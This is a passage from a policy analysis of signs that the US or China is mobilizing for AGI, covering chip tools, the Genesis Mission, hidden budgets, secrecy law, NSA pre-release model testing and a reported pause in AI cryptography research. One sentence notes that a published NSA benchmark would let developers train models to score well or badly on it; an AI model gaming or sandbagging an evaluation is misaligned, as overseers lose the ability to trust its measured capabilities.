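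The chief executive may still be right about commercial production, as distinct from a prototype. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the machine had still made no chips in August 2026. China was making about five older lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Anyone who had taken the label "Manhattan Project" as a forecast would have overestimated the programme's progress, just as analysts had underestimated it a year earlier.

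Since the exposure, the people involved have started to talk. In September 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei was funding China's lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into the chipmaker SMIC, which supports the claim that Huawei has a coordinating role. The flagship machine depended on lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development, but there was no timetable (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

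A Shanghai startup called Langdao Silex also unveiled an EUV light source that month and promised to commercialize it in three to five years. Jo (2026) interviewed Korean specialists for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, and they were unimpressed. They suspected that such claims came from a wish to persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless, and from pressure on state-funded researchers to show results. Khrushchev had similarly talked up Soviet missiles. In this field, a public announcement of progress is now weaker evidence than a job notice was in 2025.

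The declared purpose of all this is independence in chips, so by itself it is industrial policy and says little about AGI.

### Traces, delays and readings

Each delay runs from the decision to proceed, where there was one.

| Trace | Delay | Who saw it | Did they read it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fission papers stop | began about 16 months before the decision; Flerov wrote to Stalin 6 months after it | physicists who followed the journals | Flerov did |
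| Priority ratings for the Manhattan Project | 9 months (AA-3), 11 months (AAA) | suppliers, War Production Board officials, rival buyers | No; the basic rating looked ordinary |
| Silver from the Treasury | 10 months | a few Treasury officials | No |
| Land at Oak Ridge | 11 months | evicted families and their neighbours | Partly; a secret army site, purpose unknown |
| Censors' list of forbidden subjects | 20 months | some 13,000 newspapers, and radio stations | Partly; the subject was plain, the scale was not |
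| Hidden money and constituents' gossip | 20 to 40 months | Truman, Engel, appropriators | Partly; they saw a huge project and suspected waste |
| Fallout from the first Soviet bomb | 4 years | US air force | Yes, after forecasts of mid-1953 |
| Dimona's heavy water and construction | under 2 years for the first signs; 3 years to identification | US intelligence agencies | Not until December 1960 |
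| Biopreparat's institutes and staff | about 15 years | British intelligence, through a defector | Not until October 1989 |
| German physicists still lecturing | Germany never decided to build | Peierls | Yes |
| Soviet rocket launches and boasts | no build-up on the feared scale | US intelligence agencies | No; corrected in September 1961 |
| Lighted windows and blood drives | no attack planned | KGB officers abroad | The officers doubted it; Moscow did not |
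| Chinese bonuses, patents and job notices for EUV | up to 6 years | anyone who looked; then Reuters | Rarely, before December 2025 |

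## New offices and budgets

Governments often announce AI efforts before funding them, and some are never funded. The secret programmes of the 1940s, by contrast, had money and staff long before the public had a name for them. Counting new names would therefore overestimate mobilization, so it helps to have a quick way to check whether an announced effort has money and staff.

### Telling a programme from a label

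Five questions do most of the work:

1. Does one person answer for the result?
2. Does that person have legal authority over people outside the office?
3. Does the body have its own money?
4. Does it have staff with no other job?
5. Does it have a technical goal with a date?

A committee whose members have equal authority can share information, but it will struggle to move chips from one member to another. A body without a budget has to persuade somebody else to pay for each step, and officials on loan tend to return to their own departments' work. A goal with a fixed date lets outsiders check later whether the body met it. By the end of 1942 the Manhattan Project would have met all of these criteria except the fixed date, since its deadline was the end of the war and nobody knew when that would be.

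A body can pass all five and have nothing to do with AGI, so the observer still has to read what the goal is.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its operative clauses establish a more modest effort to apply AI to scientific discovery, built on a platform that joins the Energy Department's supercomputers, federal datasets, scientific AI models and robotic laboratories. The order does not use the term AGI.

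Responsibility for the mission is split between the Secretary of Energy and the president's science adviser. The secretary implements it within the department and may delegate daily management to a senior appointee, currently Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. The adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Gil can therefore direct resources inside one department but has to negotiate with the rest of the government. He has even less authority over private companies, because the order provides for partnership and model-sharing agreements with them but doesn't let any official tell a frontier lab what to train.

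Under the mission's deadlines, the secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing resources, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge. The Department of Energy set a larger goal at the launch, promising to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, but economists could disagree for years about whether that had happened.

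Funding is the weak point. The order makes action depend on available appropriations in seven places. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate's appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. Those sums look closer to a mobilization, but they are promises from many separate organizations, some of which may be counting work they would have funded anyway.

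Genesis also divides its money among many projects. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports twelve second-phase awards, an average of roughly $13 million each, and a first-year total of 297 projects. Genesis looks much more like a large research-grants scheme with a good computer than a crash programme, which would put most of its money on one problem.

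Genesis has an official in charge, laboratories, staff and some money, but its goal is AI for science. It also does not meet most of the four conditions for a state AGI effort: no public decision names AGI as the target, no official directs a frontier-scale team's next training run, and no single chain of command controls $10 billion.

*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in the Hamiltonian Journal by Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate, treats the launch of Genesis as Washington's recognition that AGI is the central contest of the century. Pham concedes that Genesis is a government laboratory platform with no mechanism for using the private sector's scale, and proposes a federally chartered National AGI Consortium to supply one. The proposal is modeled partly on SEMATECH, a 1980s chipmaking consortium. Its fourteen member companies set the research agenda and split the $200 million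 annual budget equally with the Defense Department. A chartered AGI consortium would be an obvious indicator of mobilization, but Pham's version would still fall short of mobilization itself, because a board with a private-sector majority would run it and it could not develop its own AGI products.

The list of challenges, which the secretary must review every year, is the place to look for signs that Genesis is changing. Materials and fusion fit the present mandate, but a general-purpose frontier model with a training budget would not.

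### The words "Super Intelligence"

In AI research, superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human ability. On 29 September 2026, President Trump gave the term a different official meaning through an executive order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must use the new term and, Stan reported, stop acknowledging the old one. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order does not change the legal definition of AI.

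The order creates no office and funds nothing. Its main effect for outside observers is to make "superintelligence" an unreliable search term. An agency's request for "superintelligence" money would have deserved attention before the order, but now it may be for a chatbot that answers letters. Nine days after the order, the Energy Department described its latest Genesis awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", although it had been running the same mission for ten months. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. The site lists Genesis, faster permits for data centres, technology exports, lessons for schoolchildren and a student competition as part of that effort.

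Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The one-page document originally had no penalties or timetable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

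In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

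The Accord sets real deadlines, but they only loosely bind companies to check their own models. For now, it looks less like a mobilization programme than like light safety regulation by an administration that says it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. If the government began receiving the auditors' findings, it would learn more about what labs can do, which would help it if it later wanted control.

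Of the new bodies, the Super Intelligence Force has the most suggestive name and the least institutional substance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to the president and the White House chief of staff. The Force started with no budget or statutory authority. All four had other full-time jobs, and Ferguson's included an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Force was supposed to coordinate with.

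The White House's AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October and started a 120-day period of work, which ends around 12 February 2027 (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It first commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. It also told the labs to report incidents. Its task includes reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). An administration whose cabinet is still arguing about AI policy has probably not firmly decided to build AGI.

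The Force could still matter because an intelligence director, a Pentagon technology chief and a personnel director are the sort of people a president would need to set up a secret project, and a committee that meets regularly could become its steering group. If that happened, the answers to the five questions should change to show one full-time head, its own staff, a statute or signed order giving it powers over companies, and money.

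| | One head | Legal authority | Own money | Own staff | Technical goal with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Inside the Energy Department | Over the department's resources | Yes, but modest | Yes | Double scientific productivity within a decade |
| "Super Intelligence" order | No | Over what agencies call AI | No | No | No |
| Accord | No | None; voluntary | No | No; companies form their own teams | Safety controls, by January 2027 |
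| Super Intelligence Force | A chair with another job | None in statute | None reported | Leaders with other jobs | A report, by about February 2027 |

### The trouble with "Manhattan Project"

Officials were comparing AI to the Manhattan Project before any of these bodies existed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, nine months before Genesis was created. The phrase is therefore poor evidence of a decision to mobilize.

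Gibbons objects to the comparison on broader grounds, and says analysts have neglected three parts of it: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She grants that it captures something about power, since one president can order a nuclear launch and one chief executive can release a model that may eventually hurt many people. But the harm from a model comes later, through its users, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of selling a generally useful product to the public. Gibbons wants the government to have time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and talk of a race tends to reduce both.

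A state AGI effort could begin with an amendment to a company's contract, so the comparison with the atomic bomb project can also mislead people looking for indicators by suggesting a new secret site. The comparison is more useful for judging scale, since Genesis takes a far smaller share of national income than the bomb project did.

### How American money becomes visible

Federal money passes through five stages, and each leaves a different kind of document.

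The president's budget request comes first. Agencies publish justification books that divide it into programmes, describe the work and list what each programme received in earlier years. A reader can look for new programme numbers and for sudden funding increases under old ones. But a request shows only what the White House wants, as the fate of the $1.2 billion requested for the Department of Energy illustrates.

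Congress uses authorization acts to create programmes, set rules and recommend funding levels. The annual defence authorization act, written by the armed services committees, is the best place to look for explicit mentions of AGI. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI and what rivals are doing about them, and report by 31 January 2027. Governments usually set up such committees before they have decided anything, but the committee's report is a likely place for a proposal to appear.

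The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill of June 2025 whose stated purpose was counter-espionage, came closer to planning. It would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft, including a description of a hypothetical initiative to build such systems in a highly secure government environment. In the defence and intelligence acts for 2027 and later years, a sign to look for is a provision that names a programme, an official in charge and an amount of funding.

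An agency can spend money only if Congress appropriates it. When Congress is late, it passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding. The Energy Department is funded by one that expires on 11 December 2026. Stopgaps normally forbid new programmes, so an administration that wanted to start one quickly would need Congress to write in an exception. Such an exception would be a sign of urgency, and it would be easy to find because the text is public and contains few of them.

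After the appropriation, an agency makes an obligation, which is a legal commitment to pay somebody. USAspending.gov lists obligations, though defence contracts appear only after 90 days. The Pentagon also publishes a daily notice of unclassified contracts worth $7.5 million or more, but the announced value can be a ceiling far above the sum obligated. In June 2025 it announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototype frontier AI for national security. The last line of the notice listed $1,999,998 as obligated at the time, one per cent of the ceiling.

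| Stage | What to check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request | new or fast-growing lines in justification books | whether Congress agrees |
| Authorization | AGI by name; new offices, powers and reports | whether any money follows |
| Appropriation | bill text, committee statements, stopgap exceptions | what classified sections contain |
| Obligation | USAspending entries and their dates | classified contracts |
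| Contract notice | the sum obligated, as well as the ceiling | what the supplier will actually train |

### How it disappears

Classified budget lines are the simplest place to hide spending. The military services' published research budgets include a line called "Classified Programs", which gives a sum but no description. The Air Force's 2025 request also included about $45 billion that the Air Force doesn't control and passes on to other agencies. Intelligence agencies publish even less. The law requires the director of national intelligence to disclose the total, and the administration requested about $115 billion for national and military intelligence in 2026, but how the money is divided among agencies and projects is secret.

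Vague budget headings can hide spending without any formal secrecy, as "expediting production" did in 1944. The headings in a modern defence bill are large enough to hide a great deal. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft for 2027, covers the army's entire pay and allowances, $56 billion, in a single paragraph. The committee recommends about $1.07 trillion for the whole bill, so a $10 billion AGI project would be less than one per cent of it. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the areas in which the committee wants to add $92 billion to the president's discretionary request. They include munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding, but not AI. This is mild evidence against a large open programme, and almost none against a secret one.

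An agency can also move money after Congress has approved it. Reprogramming shifts funds within an account, and a transfer shifts them between accounts. Congress limits both. The defence appropriations act for 2024 capped the Pentagon's general transfers at $6 billion. Larger changes need approval from the committees, while smaller ones need no prior approval. The Pentagon posts its unclassified requests online. An administration could start an AGI project this way, but it could hardly take $10 billion in one year without telling some members of Congress, though it might not have to tell many. For the most sensitive "special access" programmes, the defence secretary can limit reporting to the senior members of a few committees, much as in 1944.

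An outside reader can look for unpublished spending by subtracting the published lines in an account from its total and tracking how the remainder changes from year to year. A sudden jump of $10 billion would be worth noticing, although a bomber or a set of satellites could also cause it. Suppliers' accounts offer another check, because a listed American company must disclose any customer that provides a tenth or more of its revenue, even if it can't describe the work.

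People who lose funding may complain, too. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) asked Gil about reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, and he disputed them. Whether or not the reports were right, physicists noticed a possible shift in an open programme of a few hundred million dollars. They would probably notice a larger diversion from their budgets but might never learn where the money had gone.

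### What sum would mark a change

The government figures are all small next to private spending. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports planned capital spending for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. That comes to as much as $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day, so the four companies would together spend the equivalent of the Senate's proposed Genesis budget in under six hours.

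| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Senate's proposed ceiling for Genesis, 2027 | 0.47 |
| White House request for Energy's AI and quantum office, 2027 | 1.2 |
| Companies' pledges to Genesis | 2.5 |
| Other agencies' commitments to Genesis | over 5 |
| Minimum for a state AGI effort, as defined here | 10 |
| US intelligence request, 2026 | about 115 |
| Capital spending of four technology companies, 2026 | up to 740 |
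| Senate's defence appropriations bill, 2027 | 1,073 |

Headline totals for "defence AI" don't help much with the comparison. The Pentagon's 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, which had its own heading for the first time. That is more than the minimum in the table, but most of it was for uncrewed aircraft and other vehicles. Autonomous drones count as AI spending by any ordinary definition, but even tripling the budget for them would have no bearing on whether the state is building AGI.

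A sum of $10 billion or more, under one official, for training or directing frontier models would change this assessment. That is about 21 times the Senate's figure for Genesis and far more than an agency needs to buy access to existing models. Even a $1 billion budget line for training a general-purpose model inside one agency would be new and worth a close look.

Suppose a mobilizing government would show such a $10 billion line in its public budget 40% of the time, and a government that was not mobilizing would do so only 2% of the time. Seeing the line would give a likelihood ratio of 20 and raise a 10% estimate of mobilization to about 69%. Not seeing it would give a ratio of 0.6 / 0.98, or about 0.61, and lower the estimate only to about 6%. These numbers are guesses, but seeing the line is probably stronger evidence than not seeing it, partly because a mobilizing government may keep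 its spending secret. It may also decide that directing the spending of companies that spend $2 billion a day is cheaper than matching it. Soft nationalization could give the state an enormous amount of computing power while the federal budget showed little more than spending on lawyers and inspectors.

### China's commission and its funds

The five questions are less useful for China. The body most likely to direct a Chinese effort is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party created in March 2023. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the seven-person Politburo Standing Committee, heads it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles its administrative work. The commission doesn't publish its own budget or a full list of members, and it hasn't announced a date for AGI.

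An American body with no statute and no budget is probably weak, but a Chinese party commission can lack both and still outrank every ministry that has them, because it can tell the ministries what to fund. The commission's existence is little evidence of mobilization for AGI, since it covers all of science and technology, but observers shouldn't assume it is weak because it has no budget line.

State funds are more visible. Pham cites a trillion-yuan ($138 billion) national guidance fund, set up in 2025 as a twenty-year commitment to frontier technology. The trillion is the total the government hopes to raise, much of it from local governments and private investors, and AI shares it with fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen. Spread evenly, it would be about $7 billion a year. A separate national AI fund, registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), is narrower.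 Like the guidance fund, it is consistent with industrial policy, because it invests across the industry and doesn't direct what any one laboratory trains.

Private investment in China is smaller than in America but still substantial. Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The central government's whole science and technology budget for 2025 was about 398 billion yuan. Converting these sums into dollars somewhat understates what they can buy, because engineers and construction cost less in China.

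The published budgets leave out most of what an observer would want to know. The 2025 defence budget of 1.78 trillion yuan includes almost no detail, and foreign analysts generally believe it omits some military research. Provincial and city governments pay for computing centres from their own accounts. State-owned telecommunications companies build data centres as business investments, outside the government's budget. The guidance funds buy shares, which don't look like spending on a project.

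Much of this can be traced through other public sources. Company registries show who owns a new fund and how much capital it has, state-owned companies publish annual reports, and public bodies advertise tenders. The strongest financial sign would be about 70 billion yuan (roughly $10 billion) going from several state sources to one laboratory or a group of laboratories under one director. An observer would have to add up that total from registries and tenders, because it would be unlikely to appear in any Chinese budget document.

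## Classification and limits on publication

The US government's power to keep AI research secret depends mostly on who did the work. It has strong powers over research that it owns or pays for, but weak ones over research that private companies do with their own money, which is where nearly all frontier AI comes from. In late 2026 it still seems to have got three companies to stop a line of research, apparently by asking them to.

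### What officials can classify

Classification is a legal decision that only people the state has approved may see certain information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the main US rules. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The subject must also be on a list that includes weapons, intelligence methods and science related to national security, and officials must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security.

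The National Security Agency, which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, can classify what its own mathematicians discover. The Pentagon can classify a study that a lab does under contract. Neither can classify a training method that a lab's engineers developed with the company's own money, no matter how useful it would be to China.

A contract is the easiest way around this limit. If a company does research for the government, or jointly with it, officials may be able to classify the results. For this reason, one provision of a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 is worth watching. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint research and development. The stated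 purpose is protection, but joint research might also allow officials to classify part of a lab's work.

Government review before publication might show in the papers. Researchers with Pentagon funding often need approval before they publish, and their papers then carry a line such as "approved for public release". That line on a frontier lab's paper about training methods would mean an official had read the paper before it was published.

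A 1985 directive, NSDD-189, instead favors open publication. President Reagan signed it after several years of argument over how much Soviet scientists were learning from American research. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish and share, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control, the government should classify the work instead of inventing looser restrictions. The directive covers federally funded research and excludes proprietary research, so it offers little protection to a frontier lab that funds its own work and keeps its methods secret.

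NSDD-189 still appears to be in force. A president could replace it without Congress, and university administrators would probably notice first, because their grants would include new conditions.

### Patent secrecy orders

Patent law is the exception to the rule about ownership. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies even to inventions made privately without government help. If the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security, the patents commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, according to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025). Some orders only forbid export, while others classify the application. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) writes that an order lasts a year, that the government can renew it indefinitely,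 and that an inventor who publishes anyway risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's yearly counts up to 2024. The 2025 figures come from two weaker sources, Hansen and an unsigned web article titled *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), but they are consistent with the earlier totals.

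| Fiscal year | New orders | Rescinded | In effect at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 18 |

New secrecy orders nearly tripled to 356 in 2024, but the increase is weak evidence of a clampdown. None of the orders applied to private inventors, and the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of them, so the government was mostly restricting itself and its contractors. The number of new orders fell the next year. The total in effect is an even weaker indicator because it mostly reflects how rarely agencies rescind old orders.

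An observer would learn more from the columns for private inventors and for the NSA. The NSA sponsored two new orders in 2024 and none in the four years before. Fifty in one year, many of them on private applicants, would deserve attention, though the counts come out only once a year and don't give the subject of any invention.

The Act covers only inventions that someone tries to patent, which is its bigger weakness for AI. A lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret never sends it to the Patent Office, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover such methods.

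### Exports, and secrets from birth

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending controlled technical information abroad or sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. Published information and fundamental research are largely exempt, so the less a lab publishes, the more of its work the department can regulate.

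Export controls are the tool that has changed most. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The temporary controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the government could still act quickly against one company. The Commerce Department can add AI technology to its control list without a new statute. A general rule would appear in the Federal Register, but the department can also tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence. Nvidia disclosed such a letter in 2022 because it had shareholders to inform, but a company without public shareholders might not disclose one.

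The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains the strictest American secrecy rule. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone thinks of it, without an official's decision, even if the person worked alone from public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from interviews and open literature. A judge reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

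Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the Act could already apply to AI. If a chatbot explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating restricted data. If anyone can extract the same information from a model's downloadable weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. The Energy Department could subpoena the developer, and the attorney general could ask a court to block a release. This reading of the law is plausible, but it concerns nuclear information contained in a model. Making a better training method secret from birth would take a new act of Congress, because such a method has nothing to do with bomb design.

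| Legal tool | Reach over a private lab's own AI research | What would extend it | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | None, unless the government owns, commissions or controls the work | A contract or joint project | Contract notices; release marks on papers |
| Secrecy order | Only what the lab tries to patent | A new law | Yearly counts |
| Export controls | Unpublished technical knowledge shared with foreigners | A Commerce rule or private letter | Federal Register notices; company filings |
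| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear secrets that a model holds or reveals | A new law | A subpoena, lawsuit or bill |

A bill to make some AI research "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created, would be one of the clearest indicators of mobilization, since no ordinary procurement or industrial policy requires it. But Congress would have to debate at least part of the bill in public, so a government that preferred to move quietly would first try to restrict publication through contracts.

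### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which rejected licensing in favour of voluntary review. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

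An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day window, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing because he thought it might hinder America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a critic, Christopher Koopman, who pointed out that a company can't refuse the label even if it declines to hand over its model. The company may not learn how its model scored, since officials share assessments only "as appropriate".

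The framework was due by 1 August, but the government has not published it, so outsiders don't know what the threshold is, which models exceed it or what labs have agreed to. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the order left the key term undefined, and that participating companies might face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data.

This secrecy applies to a test rather than to research. The NSA writes the tasks, runs them and records the scores, so the results are government information and officials can classify them without affecting the lab's rights. The lab still owns its model and may publish how it built it. Publishing the benchmark would show hackers which attacks worry the NSA and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. A government with no interest in building AGI would probably classify it for these reasons too,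 so the secrecy by itself should barely change an observer's estimate of whether a government is mobilizing for AGI.

If the government were keeping AI research secret, a lab's employees would be unable to discuss their own results, including ones they reached without government help. The order doesn't provide for that, and it limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities. A classified test of how well models carry out AI research would fit a state AGI effort much better, as would officials getting access during training to change what the lab trained next.

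Officials may already be using the voluntary system more forcefully than its text suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article doesn't name a source for this or any of the models. If it is right, the government nearly has a veto over releases, even without a licensing law, because companies comply when asked. But blocking releases is regulation and falls short of mobilization.

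### The pause in cryptography research

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained part of the reason in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or exact timelines, and were making it harder for their models to help anyone attack widely used cryptography.

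That much is on the record. The statement doesn't mention any request to stop research, and Google didn't sign it.

The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research because the NSA asked, according to the Reuters account in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work had effectively stopped in November. One of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October, which had set it back nearly two months. The New York Times had already reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the agency's request. VandeHei also describes a request from the administration, but says it is unclear whether all the labs complied.

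The same two people described rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work. Commercial users would find it harder to make models search for weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) describes a directive that would also cut academic researchers off from AI tools for cryptography work, and notes that the NSA's legal authority is unclear.

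Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the pause on the record. He told a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do this research, including "who sees what when". On 8 December, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and was protecting the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). This denied a broader claim than the press had reported. The agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

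The pause very probably happened in some form. The proposed rules are less certain, and the clearance proposal has a legal gap because the government can't classify what a company discovers with its own money. The NSA would need the labs to agree, perhaps by contract, or Congress to pass a law. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers feared losing access to their own work once officials classified it. That could happen, but probably only after their employer had signed an agreement.

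This is weak evidence of mobilization for AGI. A code-breaking agency has good reason to worry when private software starts finding weaknesses in encryption, whatever its government thinks about AGI. The pause fits mobilization poorly because it slowed American labs when, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The demand for a first look fits slightly better because it would let the state use the research as well as slow it, but the use would be breaking codes. If a mobilizing government would have acted this way 60% of the time and any other government 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a 10% estimate that the government is mobilizing rises to about 12%.

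The episode is more useful as a measure of how well secrecy works. An informal request, with no published order, seems to have stopped work at three competing companies. The first press report of a pause came on 30 November and covered only OpenAI. If Anthropic did stop in October, that report came one to two months later, a short delay by the standards of the Manhattan Project.

### The NSA and cryptographers before 2026

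The NSA has tried to limit private cryptography research many times. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society, on his own behalf, to warn that presenting papers on codes at an international meeting might violate arms export law. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who had helped invent public-key cryptography the year before, presented his students' work himself because he had tenure and less to lose. In 1978 the Patent Office put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. Davida and the Seattle group complained publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

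The NSA then asked cryptographers to send it their papers voluntarily before publication, and from the early 1980s some did. It also sought influence through funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, that the NSA wanted to pay for part of a research project that the foundation would normally have funded. Adleman objected because he feared that the money would come with secrecy requirements.

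In the 1990s, the dispute shifted from research papers to products. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, describes the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device for which the government would have held copies of the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually abandoned it. Export law still treated strong encryption software as a munition, but the government relaxed most of the controls by 2000, partly because of industry pressure and lawsuits arguing that code is speech.

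For about twenty years the NSA pressured cryptographers because their work threatened its ability to read other people's messages, not as part of a crash programme. Observers should therefore expect similar pressure whenever cryptography advances sharply. Pressure on researchers who study how to train more capable models would be much stronger evidence of mobilization for AGI, because the agency has no history of pressuring them.

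Davida and Hellman worked at universities, wanted to publish, and could complain to reporters under their own names. The researchers under pressure in 2026 work for companies that had their own reasons to cooperate with the government. Their frustration reached the press through anonymous sources, so observers may wait a long time for one of them to protest under their own name, as Davida did.

### Measuring a fall in publication

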